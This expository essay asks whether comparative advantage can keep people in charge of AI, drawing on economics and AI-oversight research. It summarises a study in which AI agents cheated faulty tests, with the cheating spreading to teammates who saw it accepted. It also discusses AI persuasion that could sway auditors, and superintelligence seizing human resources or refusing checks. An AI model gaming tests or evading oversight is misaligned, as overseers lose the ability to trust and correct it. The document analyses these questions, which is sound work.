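# Does comparative advantage apply to oversight and authority over AI?

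## What does comparative advantage say, and how did it enter the debate about controlling AI?

Comparative advantage is a theorem in economics that says two parties can both gain by specialising and trading, even when one is better at every task. David Ricardo made the idea famous in 1817 with an example about England and Portugal, and economists have since applied it to people, firms and machines as well as countries.

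The theorem now comes up regularly in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Most writers who use it are asking whether anyone will still pay people to work if AI comes to outperform them at everything. Comparative advantage gives a reason to think so. A bolder argument extends that reasoning from work to control. It holds that people would go on checking, steering and if necessary stopping AI systems that surpass them, because human effort would be worth most in those tasks. If this were right, people could stay in charge of machines smarter than they are without having to outwit them, because the economic benefits would be enough to sustain the arrangement.

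### Ricardo's cloth and wine

Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, imagined England and Portugal each making cloth and wine. In England, a certain quantity of cloth takes the labour of 100 men for a year, and a certain quantity of wine takes 120. In Portugal, the same cloth takes 90 men and the same wine 80. On the usual modern reading, Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning that it gets more of either from the same labour. Portugal can still gain by importing English cloth.

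That conclusion rests on the wrong comparison. The right one is between opportunity costs, meaning how much of one thing each party gives up to do another. English workers making one unit of cloth use labour that could have made 100/120 of a unit of wine, or about 0.83. Portuguese workers making one unit of cloth give up 90/80 units of wine, or about 1.13. So England gives up less wine for each unit of cloth, even though it needs more labour to make it.

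| | Labour for one unit of cloth | Labour for one unit of wine | Wine given up per unit of cloth | Cloth given up per unit of wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 1.13 | 0.89 |

A party has a comparative advantage in a task when it can do the task at a lower opportunity cost than the other party, regardless of which one is better at it outright. In this example, England has a comparative advantage in cloth and Portugal has one in wine.

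Suppose each country wants one unit of each good. Without trade, England needs 220 men and Portugal 170. If England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they swap one unit of cloth for one of wine, England needs only 200 men and Portugal 160. That frees 20 men in England and 10 in Portugal. If all the men keep working instead, the two countries together produce 2.2 units of cloth and 2.125 of wine, up from two of each.

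The two countries could also trade at rates other than one for one. England gains if it gets more than 0.83 units of wine for a unit of cloth, and Portugal gains if it gives less than 1.13. Portugal gets almost all the benefit near the lower figure, and England does near the upper one. The labour each country needs to make the goods determines this range, but not the exact rate within it.

There is also a case with no gain at all. If Portugal needed 75 men for cloth and 90 for wine, it would still beat England at both, but a unit of its cloth would cost 0.83 units of wine, exactly as in England, and neither side would have a reason to trade. The theorem needs the two parties' strengths to differ in proportion. (They usually do, which is why popular accounts can get away with the claim that everyone has a comparative advantage in something.)

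Those accounts often leave out Ricardo's condition that English capital and workers must stay in England. If they could move freely, he wrote, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would do better if Portugal made both goods. He thought capital mostly stayed at home because its owners felt it was insecure "when not under the immediate control of its owner", and because people dislike living under a strange government and new laws. So in the theory's founding text, trade between unequal partners depends partly on owners' reluctance to put their property where they cannot watch over it.

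Ricardo also did not treat a country's speciality as permanent. If England discovers a better way of making wine, it may stop importing wine, and if the improvement is large enough, the two countries may swap roles, with England making all the wine and Portugal all the cloth. In a footnote, Ricardo applied the same reasoning to two men who can both make shoes and hats, one of them better at both, so the theorem never depended on the traders being nations.

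The example proves only that some set of exchanges would leave both countries better off than no trade, which is less than the theorem is reputed to show. The gain might be tiny, and an English clothworker's wage might not cover his rent. The arithmetic also doesn't address who governs whom. Trading cloth gives neither the buyer, Portugal, nor the seller, England, any say in how the other runs its affairs. The example assumes that each country owns its own labour and can refuse a bad deal.

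### Words for who is in charge

Questions about who governs whom need a different vocabulary, and the example of a homeowner hiring a builder illustrates most of it. The homeowner is the principal, the party on whose behalf someone works. The builder is the agent, the party who does the work. The agent may know more than the principal or want something different, such as to finish early.

Oversight is watching and checking another's work so that someone can find errors or misconduct and act on them. Authority is the right to decide a matter, even against the judgment of someone who knows more. A homeowner, for example, may put the kitchen on the north side against the builder's good advice. A veto is the narrower right to stop an action without having to propose a better one. Correction means changing what an agent does or aims at. A homeowner usually corrects a builder by giving new instructions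 or firing them, while correcting an AI system can mean retraining it or switching it off.

A person can have oversight without authority, or authority without oversight. A surveyor who inspects a roof for a fee exercises oversight but has no authority over the house. The owner keeps all of that authority, even while spending a year abroad and overseeing nothing. Ricardo's reasoning looks as if it could apply to oversight, since oversight takes up somebody's time and somebody else could do it instead. The reasoning seems less applicable to authority, so anyone who argues from one to the other has to justify that step.

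### From trade to jobs

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) did much to popularize the jobs argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Smith accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every conceivable task, though technologists assumed he was underrating it whenever he told them that people might keep good jobs. His first example, an old textbook one, is a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because he can spend the time he would have spent typing on deals.

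The second illustration puts AI in the venture capitalist's place. Suppose a given amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human works as the doctor, they produce $2,200 in total. If the AI is the doctor instead, the human must find other work, which Smith takes to be worth much less than $200, so the total is below $1,200. Having the human work as the doctor therefore produces more value, even though the AI is five times as productive at the job.

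This works because the same computing power cannot be used in two places at once. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint because it limits AI but not people, who need no computer chips to think. Energy and land are not producer-specific, because people need them too. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but this did not save them, because the land and labour used to keep them had become more valuable elsewhere. Smith accepts that AI's owners could in principle bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford food.

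Many readers thought he was promising jobs for everyone. He corrected this in a preface when he reposted the essay in 2026, writing that plentiful, well-paid human work is possible but depends on some limit on AI that does not equally limit people. He now reads the post as a case for laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land. The rebuttal *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that economic models rest on simplifying assumptions that may not hold in an economy full of AI.

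A more recent version addresses the worry that AI will keep improving until no work is left for people. In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, the economist Josh Hendrickson (2026) starts with two gardeners. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty gives up 2 carrots for each banana she grows, and Adam gives up 4, so Betty should grow the bananas and Adam the carrots. Then a new technology makes Adam ten times more productive at both. He can now grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas, far more of either than Betty can. But he still gives up 4 carrots for each banana, so the same division of labour remains the best one. An equal improvement across all tasks can change who is more productive outright, but it doesn't change comparative advantage.

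Hendrickson then writes the choice between workers and AI as a comparison of unit costs. Let *w* be the wage, *c* the price of a unit of computing power, and *L(j)* and *A(j)* the productivity of workers and of AI at some task *j*. Employers give the task to people when

*w / L(j) < c / A(j)*

or, rearranged, when *A(j) / L(j) < c / w*. People keep the tasks in which AI's lead over them is smaller than the price of computing power relative to the wage. Say a unit of computing power costs 50 times an hourly wage. A task at which AI is 20 times as productive stays with people, and a task at which it is 100 times as productive does not. If AI then becomes ten times better at everything, its lead on the easier task grows to 200, and at the old prices people lose that one as well.

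Hendrickson replies that prices will change. As demand for computing power rises and demand for labour falls, the wage drops relative to *c* until some tasks are again cheaper to leave to people. In the example, *c / w* would have to rise from 50 to more than 200. He adds that a richer economy tends to split work into finer tasks and invent new ones. But his argument guarantees people a role only because they become relatively cheap, and he concedes that this would be small comfort if it left everyone at subsistence. In the comments on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a similar essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader recalls a blunt version of the objection, that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not enough pay to eat.

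These arguments share the assumption that people remain in control. Smith explicitly assumes that people own the AI and receive the profits from it, and he worries that AI might one day successfully demand ownership of itself. *AGI will not make labor worthless* likewise assumes that people control the wealth that automation creates. These writers need some such assumption because they are asking what people will earn in a world that people still run. Their arguments can't be used unchanged to show that people will keep running it, because human control is already a premise.

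### From jobs to control

Few writers have tried to argue directly from comparative advantage to human control of AI. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* comes closest, in a passage arguing that scarce computing power forces machines to specialise and so turns them into instruments that amplify human judgment. The claim about specialisation follows Ricardo, but the conclusion that machines become instruments needs further argument. In Ricardo's own example, Portugal specialises in wine without becoming an instrument of any other country.

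The best-known prediction that people will work mainly as controllers of AI has a different origin. It comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to take over more and more physical and cognitive tasks, and a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling it. They draw an analogy with factories. Most work was manual before the Industrial Revolution. Machines then took over one manual task after another, and factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring automated lines, programming robots, managing quality checks and dealing with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor think office work will change in the same way, with a good deal of effort also going into specification, or stating exactly what one wants done.

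They count many methods as control. One is human-in-the-loop control, in which a person reviews and approves every AI decision. They consider this an extreme form of oversight and mostly a poor one, because the reviewer either starts approving decisions without scrutiny or loses out to a faster competitor who skips the review. They have more hope for periodic audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, automatic circuit breakers, and strict limits on what a system can access. They also include using simpler, more reliable AI systems to supervise more capable ones.

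They expect the market to be the main force bringing this about. They think AI that nobody controls properly will make too many mistakes to be worth deploying, so firms will pay for control, and regulation should reinforce the habit. This is plausible, but a firm that wants fewer errors will buy whatever reduces them most cheaply, so the market will favour human controllers only as long as people are the cheapest way to reduce them.

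Narayanan and Kapoor believe people can control AI, but their argument doesn't rely on Ricardo's theorem. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent and focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always increased by using tools. They regard AI as another tool, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. They treat chess as an exception, because a person teamed with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it, but they expect few important tasks to resemble chess. Their closest point to the jobs argument is that automated goods fall in value relative to human labour, so people move on to tasks machines cannot yet do. Ricardo's theorem instead concerns tasks the stronger party could do better but leaves to the weaker one.

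The two routes to human control start from contradictory premises. People who argue from comparative advantage grant that AI is better at everything and claim that this does not matter. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI will be better, at least than people with AI assistance, and they say the control problem becomes much more tractable if they are right. Evidence that AI far outperforms people would damage their case but not the comparative advantage argument.

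In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) restated the prediction with a crane operator in place of the factory worker. The crane does the lifting while the operator stays in control. He divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and answering for the result, and argues that AI compresses only the building. He thinks evaluating AI systems is particularly hard to automate because it depends on judgment that no simple test can verify.

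The keynote is more cautious than the essay. Its framework applies unless something like recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) breaks the pattern, and Narayanan says the future he hopes for is "not guaranteed". He also puts more emphasis on politics. He argues that a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be a disaster for dignity and democracy even if those systems behaved well, and that preventing it will take policy and a fight. This implies that he doesn't think opportunity cost alone would prevent it.

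### A forecast about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor offered two predictions that others could use to test their view of human ability. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In both areas, they argued, human performance was already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve. The second prediction is important for oversight because overseers provide little check on an AI that can persuade them to go along with it.

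*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems competed against ordinary members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed the debaters what the AI would have written in their place, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

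In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. When the researchers followed up months later, most of the change in opinion had gone, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

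This does not refute the forecast as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is hardly acting against one's interests, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call the stakes low. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to earlier tests in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, arguing that people often donate of their own accord. The experiments also did not compare AI acting alone with people assisted by AI, which is the contest Narayanan and Kapoor care about most. The platform disabled copying and pasting to keep people on the human side from using AI-written text.

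The reasoning behind the forecast holds up less well than the forecast itself. If trained persuaders were already near the ceiling, AI should not have beaten champion debaters by a clear margin. The source of its advantage is also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the slowness of human thought is irrelevant in most areas. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, which suggests that it had been winning by fitting more claims into the same conversation. Participants could also barely tell when a partner was feeding them false claims. The researchers mention auditors among the people a misaligned AI might try to persuade, although no participant in these experiments was carrying out an audit.

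### Three reasons to leave a task to people

The economist Daniel Susskind imagines machines that perform every economically useful task more productively than people, and asks what paid work would be left. He identifies three limits to automation.

General equilibrium limits follow Ricardo's reasoning. Once wages and the returns to machines have adjusted, leaving people idle is wasteful, so people do some tasks that machines would do better. Preference limits arise where customers care about who does a task as well as how it turns out. Computers have played better chess than any person for decades, and people still prefer to watch people play. Someone who is dying may want the company of another being who can feel what they are going through. Moral limits apply where people think a human ought to do the task, regardless of their preferences, such as passing a criminal sentence, deciding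 to fire a weapon or making a life-or-death medical choice.

Susskind places comparative advantage under the general equilibrium limits and the "human in the loop" under the moral limits, and the two rest on different reasons. The three kinds of limit also weaken in different ways. The general equilibrium limit can persist while the wage falls towards zero, as it does in some of Susskind's models. A taste for the human touch may fade as the machine's results improve. A moral limit is secure only if the reason for it does not depend on results. Someone who wants human judges because they reach better verdicts will have to change their mind once a machine reaches better ones.

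The argument that comparative advantage will keep people in charge of AI in effect moves oversight from the third heading to the first. This is attractive because it would avoid a dispute about what is owed to human beings. It also means that human oversight would last only as long as relative costs favoured it.

### The argument, premise by premise

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

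1. AI surpasses people at every task, including the tasks of checking and directing AI.
2. At any given time there is only so much AI to go round, so using it for one task means giving up the most valuable other thing it could have done.
3. AI's lead over people is larger in some tasks than in others. People therefore have a comparative advantage somewhere, and an economy that wastes nothing leaves those tasks to them.
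4. Directing AI is among those tasks. AI's lead is smallest there, because the work turns largely on what people want, which people know at little cost, and because a checker who differs from the system it checks will tend to make different mistakes.
5. Directing AI in any useful way requires the power to stop and change it. A check that can alter nothing is not worth paying for, so whoever does the directing also holds a veto and the means of correction.
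6. Firms, governments and the AI systems themselves will keep to this division of labour, because departing from it would cost them output. General improvements in AI will not upset it, since they leave relative advantages where they were.
7. Therefore people will keep both oversight of AI and authority over it, however capable it becomes.

This version of the argument is compatible with as much of the pessimist's view as possible. It doesn't require AI to be well-meaning or people to be clever. It is a reconstruction, and none of the writers discussed here defends every premise. Smith and Hendrickson argue for something close to the first three, and Smith is more careful than most about the second. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do the directing, as in the fourth premise, but they reach that conclusion by rejecting the first. None of these writers argues that comparative advantage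 can turn a job into a right to decide, as the fifth premise requires. On the sixth, Narayanan's appeal to politics suggests that he would not trust the economics to keep the arrangement in place.

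## Does oversight meet the conditions of the theorem?

Ricardo wrote about trade in cloth and wine, but economists have long applied his arithmetic to work that never crosses a border, including the division of work within a single firm. The fact that nobody exports oversight therefore doesn't rule out applying the theorem to it. Whether the theorem applies depends on whether oversight meets its conditions.

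### From traded goods to tasks

Dornbusch, Fischer and Samuelson (1977), in *Comparative Advantage, Trade, and Payments in a Ricardian Model*, extended Ricardo's example from two goods to a continuous range of them. For each good *z* they divide the labour that one unit needs abroad by the labour it needs at home, and call the ratio *A(z)*. They then line the goods up from the highest ratio to the lowest. The home country makes every good for which

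*w(home) / w(foreign) ≤ A(z)*

where *w* is the wage. Somewhere along the line lies a borderline good that costs the same in both places. The home country makes everything before it and the foreign country makes everything after it.

If tasks replace goods, and people and AI replace the two countries, this becomes the rule Hendrickson uses to work out which tasks employers leave to people. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race Between Machine and Man* uses a model of this kind to study automation. In the model, machines take over tasks people used to do, while new versions of tasks appear in which people have the comparative advantage. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) applies the same logic inside firms that employ both people and AI. In one of its illustrations, the AI becomes three times as competent, and people who are good at coordinating others move into teams of AI workers and keep their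 jobs. People whose strength was doing the work themselves lose their jobs, and wages fall for both groups.

So it is fair to treat checking as a task and ask who should do it, but these models don't show that people will have an advantage in it. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have the advantage in new tasks. The illustration in *Organizing Intelligence* holds the AI's coordinating ability low and fixed while its competence rises from 4 to 12, so the coordinators are safe because the illustration assumes that AI won't learn to coordinate better.

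The models also assume several conditions that are easy to miss because Ricardo's example meets them so easily. The outputs are separate, since Portugal can make wine whether or not anyone makes cloth. A roll of cloth is worth the same whoever wove it. Amounts add up, so two half-rolls make a roll. Each country owns the resources it works with, and each can refuse a bad deal and go back to making both goods itself.

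### Checking somebody else's invoices

Suppose that in an hour an AI can either do 100 analyses or check 50 invoices from an outside company, and a person can either do 1 analysis or check 2 invoices. The AI is far better at both. But the AI gives up 2 analyses for each invoice it checks, while the person gives up only half of one, so the person has the comparative advantage in checking.

The firm needs two invoices checked every hour. If the AI checks them, it has time for 96 analyses and the person does 1, for a total of 97. If the person checks them, the AI does 100 analyses, so the firm gains 3 an hour. Any exchange rate between 0.5 and 2 analyses per check leaves both the AI and the person better off than working alone.

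Checking invoices is a form of oversight that meets the theorem's conditions, provided the person owns her time and can turn the job down. Invoices need checking whether or not anyone does any analyses, a correct check is worth the same whoever does it, and fifty checks are worth fifty times as much as one.

But it gives her only a small share of that oversight. Suppose the firm wants one invoice checked for every analysis. The best arrangement then produces about 35 of each per hour. The person spends all her time checking but does only 2 of the checks, under 6% of the total, while the AI does the other 33.

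### Checking one's own work

Now suppose the analyses being checked are the AI's own. The AI can still reread 50 an hour and may well catch slips. But it can't produce an independent check, because the value of such a check depends on who makes it.

Much of accounting practice depends on having work checked by someone who did not do it. Under separation of duties, a firm does not let the clerk who approves payments also reconcile the bank statement, because one clerk doing both could steal money and hide the theft. The firm gives the reconciliation to a second clerk, who may be slower and less qualified than the first. Rules on auditor independence follow similar reasoning. A company's chief accountant may know the books better than any outside auditor and could review them in half the time, but shareholders would not accept the result as an audit.

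Some evidence suggests that AI systems share the weakness these rules guard against. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which AI judges tended to favour their own output even when it was objectively worse. The size of the bias is less certain, since *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements counted a strong model's correct preference for its own better answers as bias. The case for separation of duties doesn't depend on the size of the bias, because the rule is a precaution that applies even to a clerk who may be honest.

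The AI's entry in the table of checks therefore drops from 50 to zero. Only the person can supply independent checks of the AI, because the AI can't produce one however many analyses it gives up. It therefore has no opportunity cost to compare with the person's, which is half an analysis per check.

The person has an absolute advantage here, which puts her in a better position than comparative advantage could. Ricardo's theorem explains why Portugal buys cloth that it could make with less labour than England, whereas here the person can produce two checks and the AI none. Defending human oversight this way also means giving up the premise that AI surpasses people at every task, including checking. Her position is secure only as long as she remains the sole supplier of checks.

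### A second AI

Suppose another AI arrives that can do 100 analyses or 500 checks an hour. It did not write the first AI's analyses, so it can check them.

| | Analyses per hour | Independent checks of the first AI's analyses per hour | Analyses given up per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 100 | 0 | nothing to compare |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Second AI | 100 | 500 | 0.2 |

The second AI gives up a fifth of an analysis for each check, while the person gives up half of one, so she no longer has the comparative advantage in checking. Under the theorem, there is always work for her when relative costs differ, but that work is now analysis. The efficient arrangement is for her to write analyses and for an AI to check them. If she does two checks instead, she saves the second AI enough time for 0.4 of an analysis, but the firm loses the whole analysis she would have written.

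The numbers are invented, and others would give a different result. If the second AI managed only 100 checks an hour, it would give up a full analysis for each one, and the person would again have the comparative advantage in checking. The theorem allows either case, so it doesn't guarantee that people will specialise in checking. A developer who sets out to build a good checking system is trying to make the AI productive enough at checking to remove people from the job.

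The person's best reply is that the second AI isn't really independent of the first.

### Are AI checkers independent of one another?

A good checker has no stake in the outcome and doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the party it checks. An AI checking other AI systems could fail on either count, by going along with their misconduct or by missing their errors.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied misconduct by AI agents working in groups. The 17 preregistered experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents, each a model session that submitted a piece of work. Each programming problem came with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to particular tests and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified.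 An agent cheated if it made its code return the wrong answer in order to pass that test.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also placed agents in teams with a shared record of their submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and showed every agent the code of six neighbours without saying whether anyone had accepted it. Where honest agents gave no warnings, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the first cheat appeared. Warnings from honest agents kept that figure to 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

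Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and models differed a good deal. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. The study shows that an agent's conduct can change sharply when it sees what others have got away with, but not that AI checkers corrupt each other, because the agents were workers. A firm that tested each of its AI checkers alone would not know how they would behave once they shared a record.

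One experiment did include a checker, an AI reviewer that read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat went on to cheat themselves, though the record marked it as rejected in nearly every case. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, so a separate session with a separate job made it independent enough to catch this kind of cheating. These cheats were fairly easy to catch, since they were in plain view in the code and broke a written rule. But for offences like these, the person in the example could lose her place as sole supplier to a copy of the AI she was checking.

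The case against AI checkers is stronger for honest mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Models used as graders overrated weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. Using a different type of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a separate class of judging models went wrong on many of the same cases.

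### Ten reviewers who miss the same error

Shared mistakes also violate the condition that amounts add up. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of errors. If ten such reviewers miss errors independently, the chance that all ten miss a given error is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten miss the same errors, the chance is still 30%, so ten reviewers catch no more than one would.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how close real AI panels come to that second case. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using the formula

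*n(effective) = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)*

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation even an infinitely large panel would be worth less than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to do that less than once. The panel as a whole was hardly more accurate than its best member.

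Panels of ten people scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on Kohli's measure across three datasets. That is better than the AI judges, but still well short of full independence. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the right answer was whatever most people said. Newer models have since overtaken some of the AI judges, such as GPT-4o, but Kim and colleagues found that better models share more errors, so there is little reason to expect the problem to fade by itself.

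Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring production function, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, models work in which quantity can't make up for quality. A product needs *n* tasks done, each worker does theirs properly with probability *q*, and the expected value of the product depends on all the *q*s multiplied together. Ten workers who each succeed 99% of the time produce a sound product about 90% of the time. If one of them is replaced by somebody who succeeds half the time, the figure falls to 46%. Hiring two such workers for that task doesn't restore it, whereas in Ricardo's model two weavers working at half speed make as much cloth as one working at full speed.

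Checking differs from Kremer's shuttle, which needs every part to work, because one reviewer can catch an error that the others miss. Extra reviewers can therefore in principle make up for weak ones, but only to the extent that they miss different errors. The invoice example includes only output per hour, so it doesn't show whether reviewers miss the same errors.

Catching errors that AI reviewers miss gives people a better claim to a role in checking than opportunity cost does. Suppose every available AI reviewer misses the same 5 errors in each 100. Adding more AI reviewers wouldn't catch any of those five, so a person who finds one adds something they can't, even if she is slower and misses many errors that the AI catches. This is again an absolute advantage, this time over a small class of errors.

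The size of that class is unclear. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and that combining their judgments improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points. Shi, Christ and colleagues found considerable room for improvement in a larger collection of tasks, but the methods they tried for combining judgments captured little of it (*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 2026). *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI errors are positively correlated, quite strongly in forecasting and less so in predicting the results of social science studies.

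### When the check is part of the work

A check of an analysis has no value without the analysis, and placing the check in the middle of a job changes the resources needed for the rest of the job. The two are therefore not separate products, unlike cloth and wine, or an analysis and a check of somebody else's invoices.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a series of steps in a fixed order. A firm can give AI a single step and have a person verify the result, or give it several steps in a row and have a person verify only the last. If the result is bad, the AI repeats the whole sequence until it succeeds.

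The example has three steps, which take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time. Verifying one AI attempt takes 25, 3.5 and 4 units, and the AI succeeds 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If each step is assigned separately, the person does the second in 6 units, because getting a good result from the AI would take 3.5 / 0.3, or about 11.7 units of checking. The person also does the first step, by a narrow margin, and the AI does the third, for an expected total of 35.4 units. But if the AI does all three and a person verifies only the end result, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The firm therefore gives the AI the second step, even though the person would take about half as long on that step alone, because stopping for the person would interrupt the AI's run.

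Demirer and colleagues say that this overturns comparative advantage. They use the term more loosely than Ricardo did, since they count only human time and treat each additional use of AI as free. But the difficulty they identify still applies to oversight. A human checkpoint in the middle of a job takes the person's time and also loses the savings from letting the AI continue uninterrupted. They find signs of this in data on current AI use, where AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also carries out the steps on either side. In their model, making the AI more reliable never shifts a step from AI back to people.

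People keep the final check in this model, but Demirer and colleagues assume that a person can always tell a good result from a bad one, and that this takes no more effort when the AI has done three steps than when it has done one. Their example is a report, which they say takes as long to verify whether the AI only drafted it or also ran the underlying analysis. That may be true of reading the report, but it is much less likely to be true of finding a mistake in the analysis.

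### Owning the means of checking

Dornbusch and colleagues take the labour needed for each good as given, so one country can't slow another's production. In the invoice example, likewise, the person's rate of two checks an hour depends only on her. When she checks the AI's own work, her speed depends partly on the AI, which writes the analyses and may keep the records she needs to consult. If the analyses became five times as slow to check, whether through malice or because the subject had become harder, she could do 2.5 analyses of her own in the time each check took, instead of half of one.

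Comparative advantage can still hold when AI systems can copy themselves at will, although critics often object that it breaks down. In the model of Dornbusch and colleagues, a larger foreign workforce leaves the home country making a narrower range of goods, but it also raises the home country's wage relative to the foreign one, and the home country ends up better off. Copying alone would therefore leave people with fewer kinds of work at better pay. This result assumes that labour is the only resource, so it leaves out the competition for land and energy that worries Smith.

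### Freedom to refuse

That competition for resources underlies the best-known objection to using Ricardo in debates about AI. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts the theorem and works through an example with hot dogs and buns, but he objects that it assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. People could be like Smith's horses, with their work worth less to a superintelligence than the sunlight and land that keep them alive.

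*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* puts the point in terms of self-ownership. Under the theorem, both sides do at least as well as they would alone, but this guarantee means something only if each can be left alone. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still do best to divide the work by comparative advantage. The Portuguese might keep making wine, as the theorem implies they should, while the dictator took all of the gain.

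The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, replies that an AI strong enough to take everything might still choose not to. Seizing all that people have would ruin their reason to produce more. Let *S* be what the AI gets by seizing everything now, *s* what it gets in each later period after doing so, *T* what it gets each period by taxing people instead, and *δ* the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one. It prefers to tax when

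*δ(S − s) ≥ S − T*

If seizure yields 100 now and 10 in each later period, and taxation yields 40 in every period, an AI will tax people if it values the next period at least two-thirds as much as the present one. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be that patient.

The reply depends on *s* being smaller than *T*, which Yudkowsky disputes. If the land and sunlight brought in 50 a period once the people were gone, the AI would gain more from seizure, however patient it was. Even where Thompson's condition holds, people do not get much. They remain useful to the AI but have no say in what it does. In this version of his model, the AI never trades with them, and Thompson compares it to a rational autocrat.

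The theorem requires both sides to be free to refuse a trade, which raises a further problem for oversight. If the AI may decline to have its analyses checked, checking becomes a service offered to it, and it will accept only the checks it finds useful. A check against misconduct has to apply to those who would rather avoid it. A clerk who approves payments can't choose whether someone else reconciles the bank statement, because the employer has already decided. Comparative advantage can help the employer choose whom to hire to reconcile the statement, but it presupposes an employer who can insist that somebody does it.

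## If supervising is a task like any other, who should do it?

If an employer can insist on supervision, and supervising is productive work like any other, the employer still has to decide who should do it. In economists' standard models of this choice, the job goes to whoever knows the most.

### The lawyer and the secretary

Textbooks often tell Smith's story with a lawyer in place of the venture capitalist. In *No Free Lunch*, an economics textbook, Mary earns $500 an hour as a lawyer and types 100 words a minute. Her secretary, Martha, earns $10 an hour, types 40 words a minute and can't practise law. An hour of typing would cost Mary $500 in fees. Martha would take two and a half hours to do the same work but earn only $25 for it, so Mary leaves the typing to her.

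If AI is better than people at everything, AI is in Mary's position in this example and people are in Martha's. Martha has a job, but it doesn't involve telling Mary which cases to accept or how to argue them.

Mary is in charge because she owns the practice, and her authority doesn't follow from the arithmetic either. If Martha inherited the firm and became Mary's employer, Mary would still do the legal work and Martha would still be the better choice for the typing, because their opportunity costs wouldn't change.

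Under comparative advantage, people would direct AI only if directing were the task in which they lag least behind it, as typing is for Martha. In the usual economic models of supervision, directing is closer to the legal work, in which Martha lags further behind.

### How a knowledge hierarchy works

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, by the economist Luis Garicano (2000), starts from how hard it is to know in advance who can solve a given problem. One sensible response is for workers to learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the rest to a specialist, whom later papers call a solver. Call centres work this way when staff handle routine queries and transfer the others.

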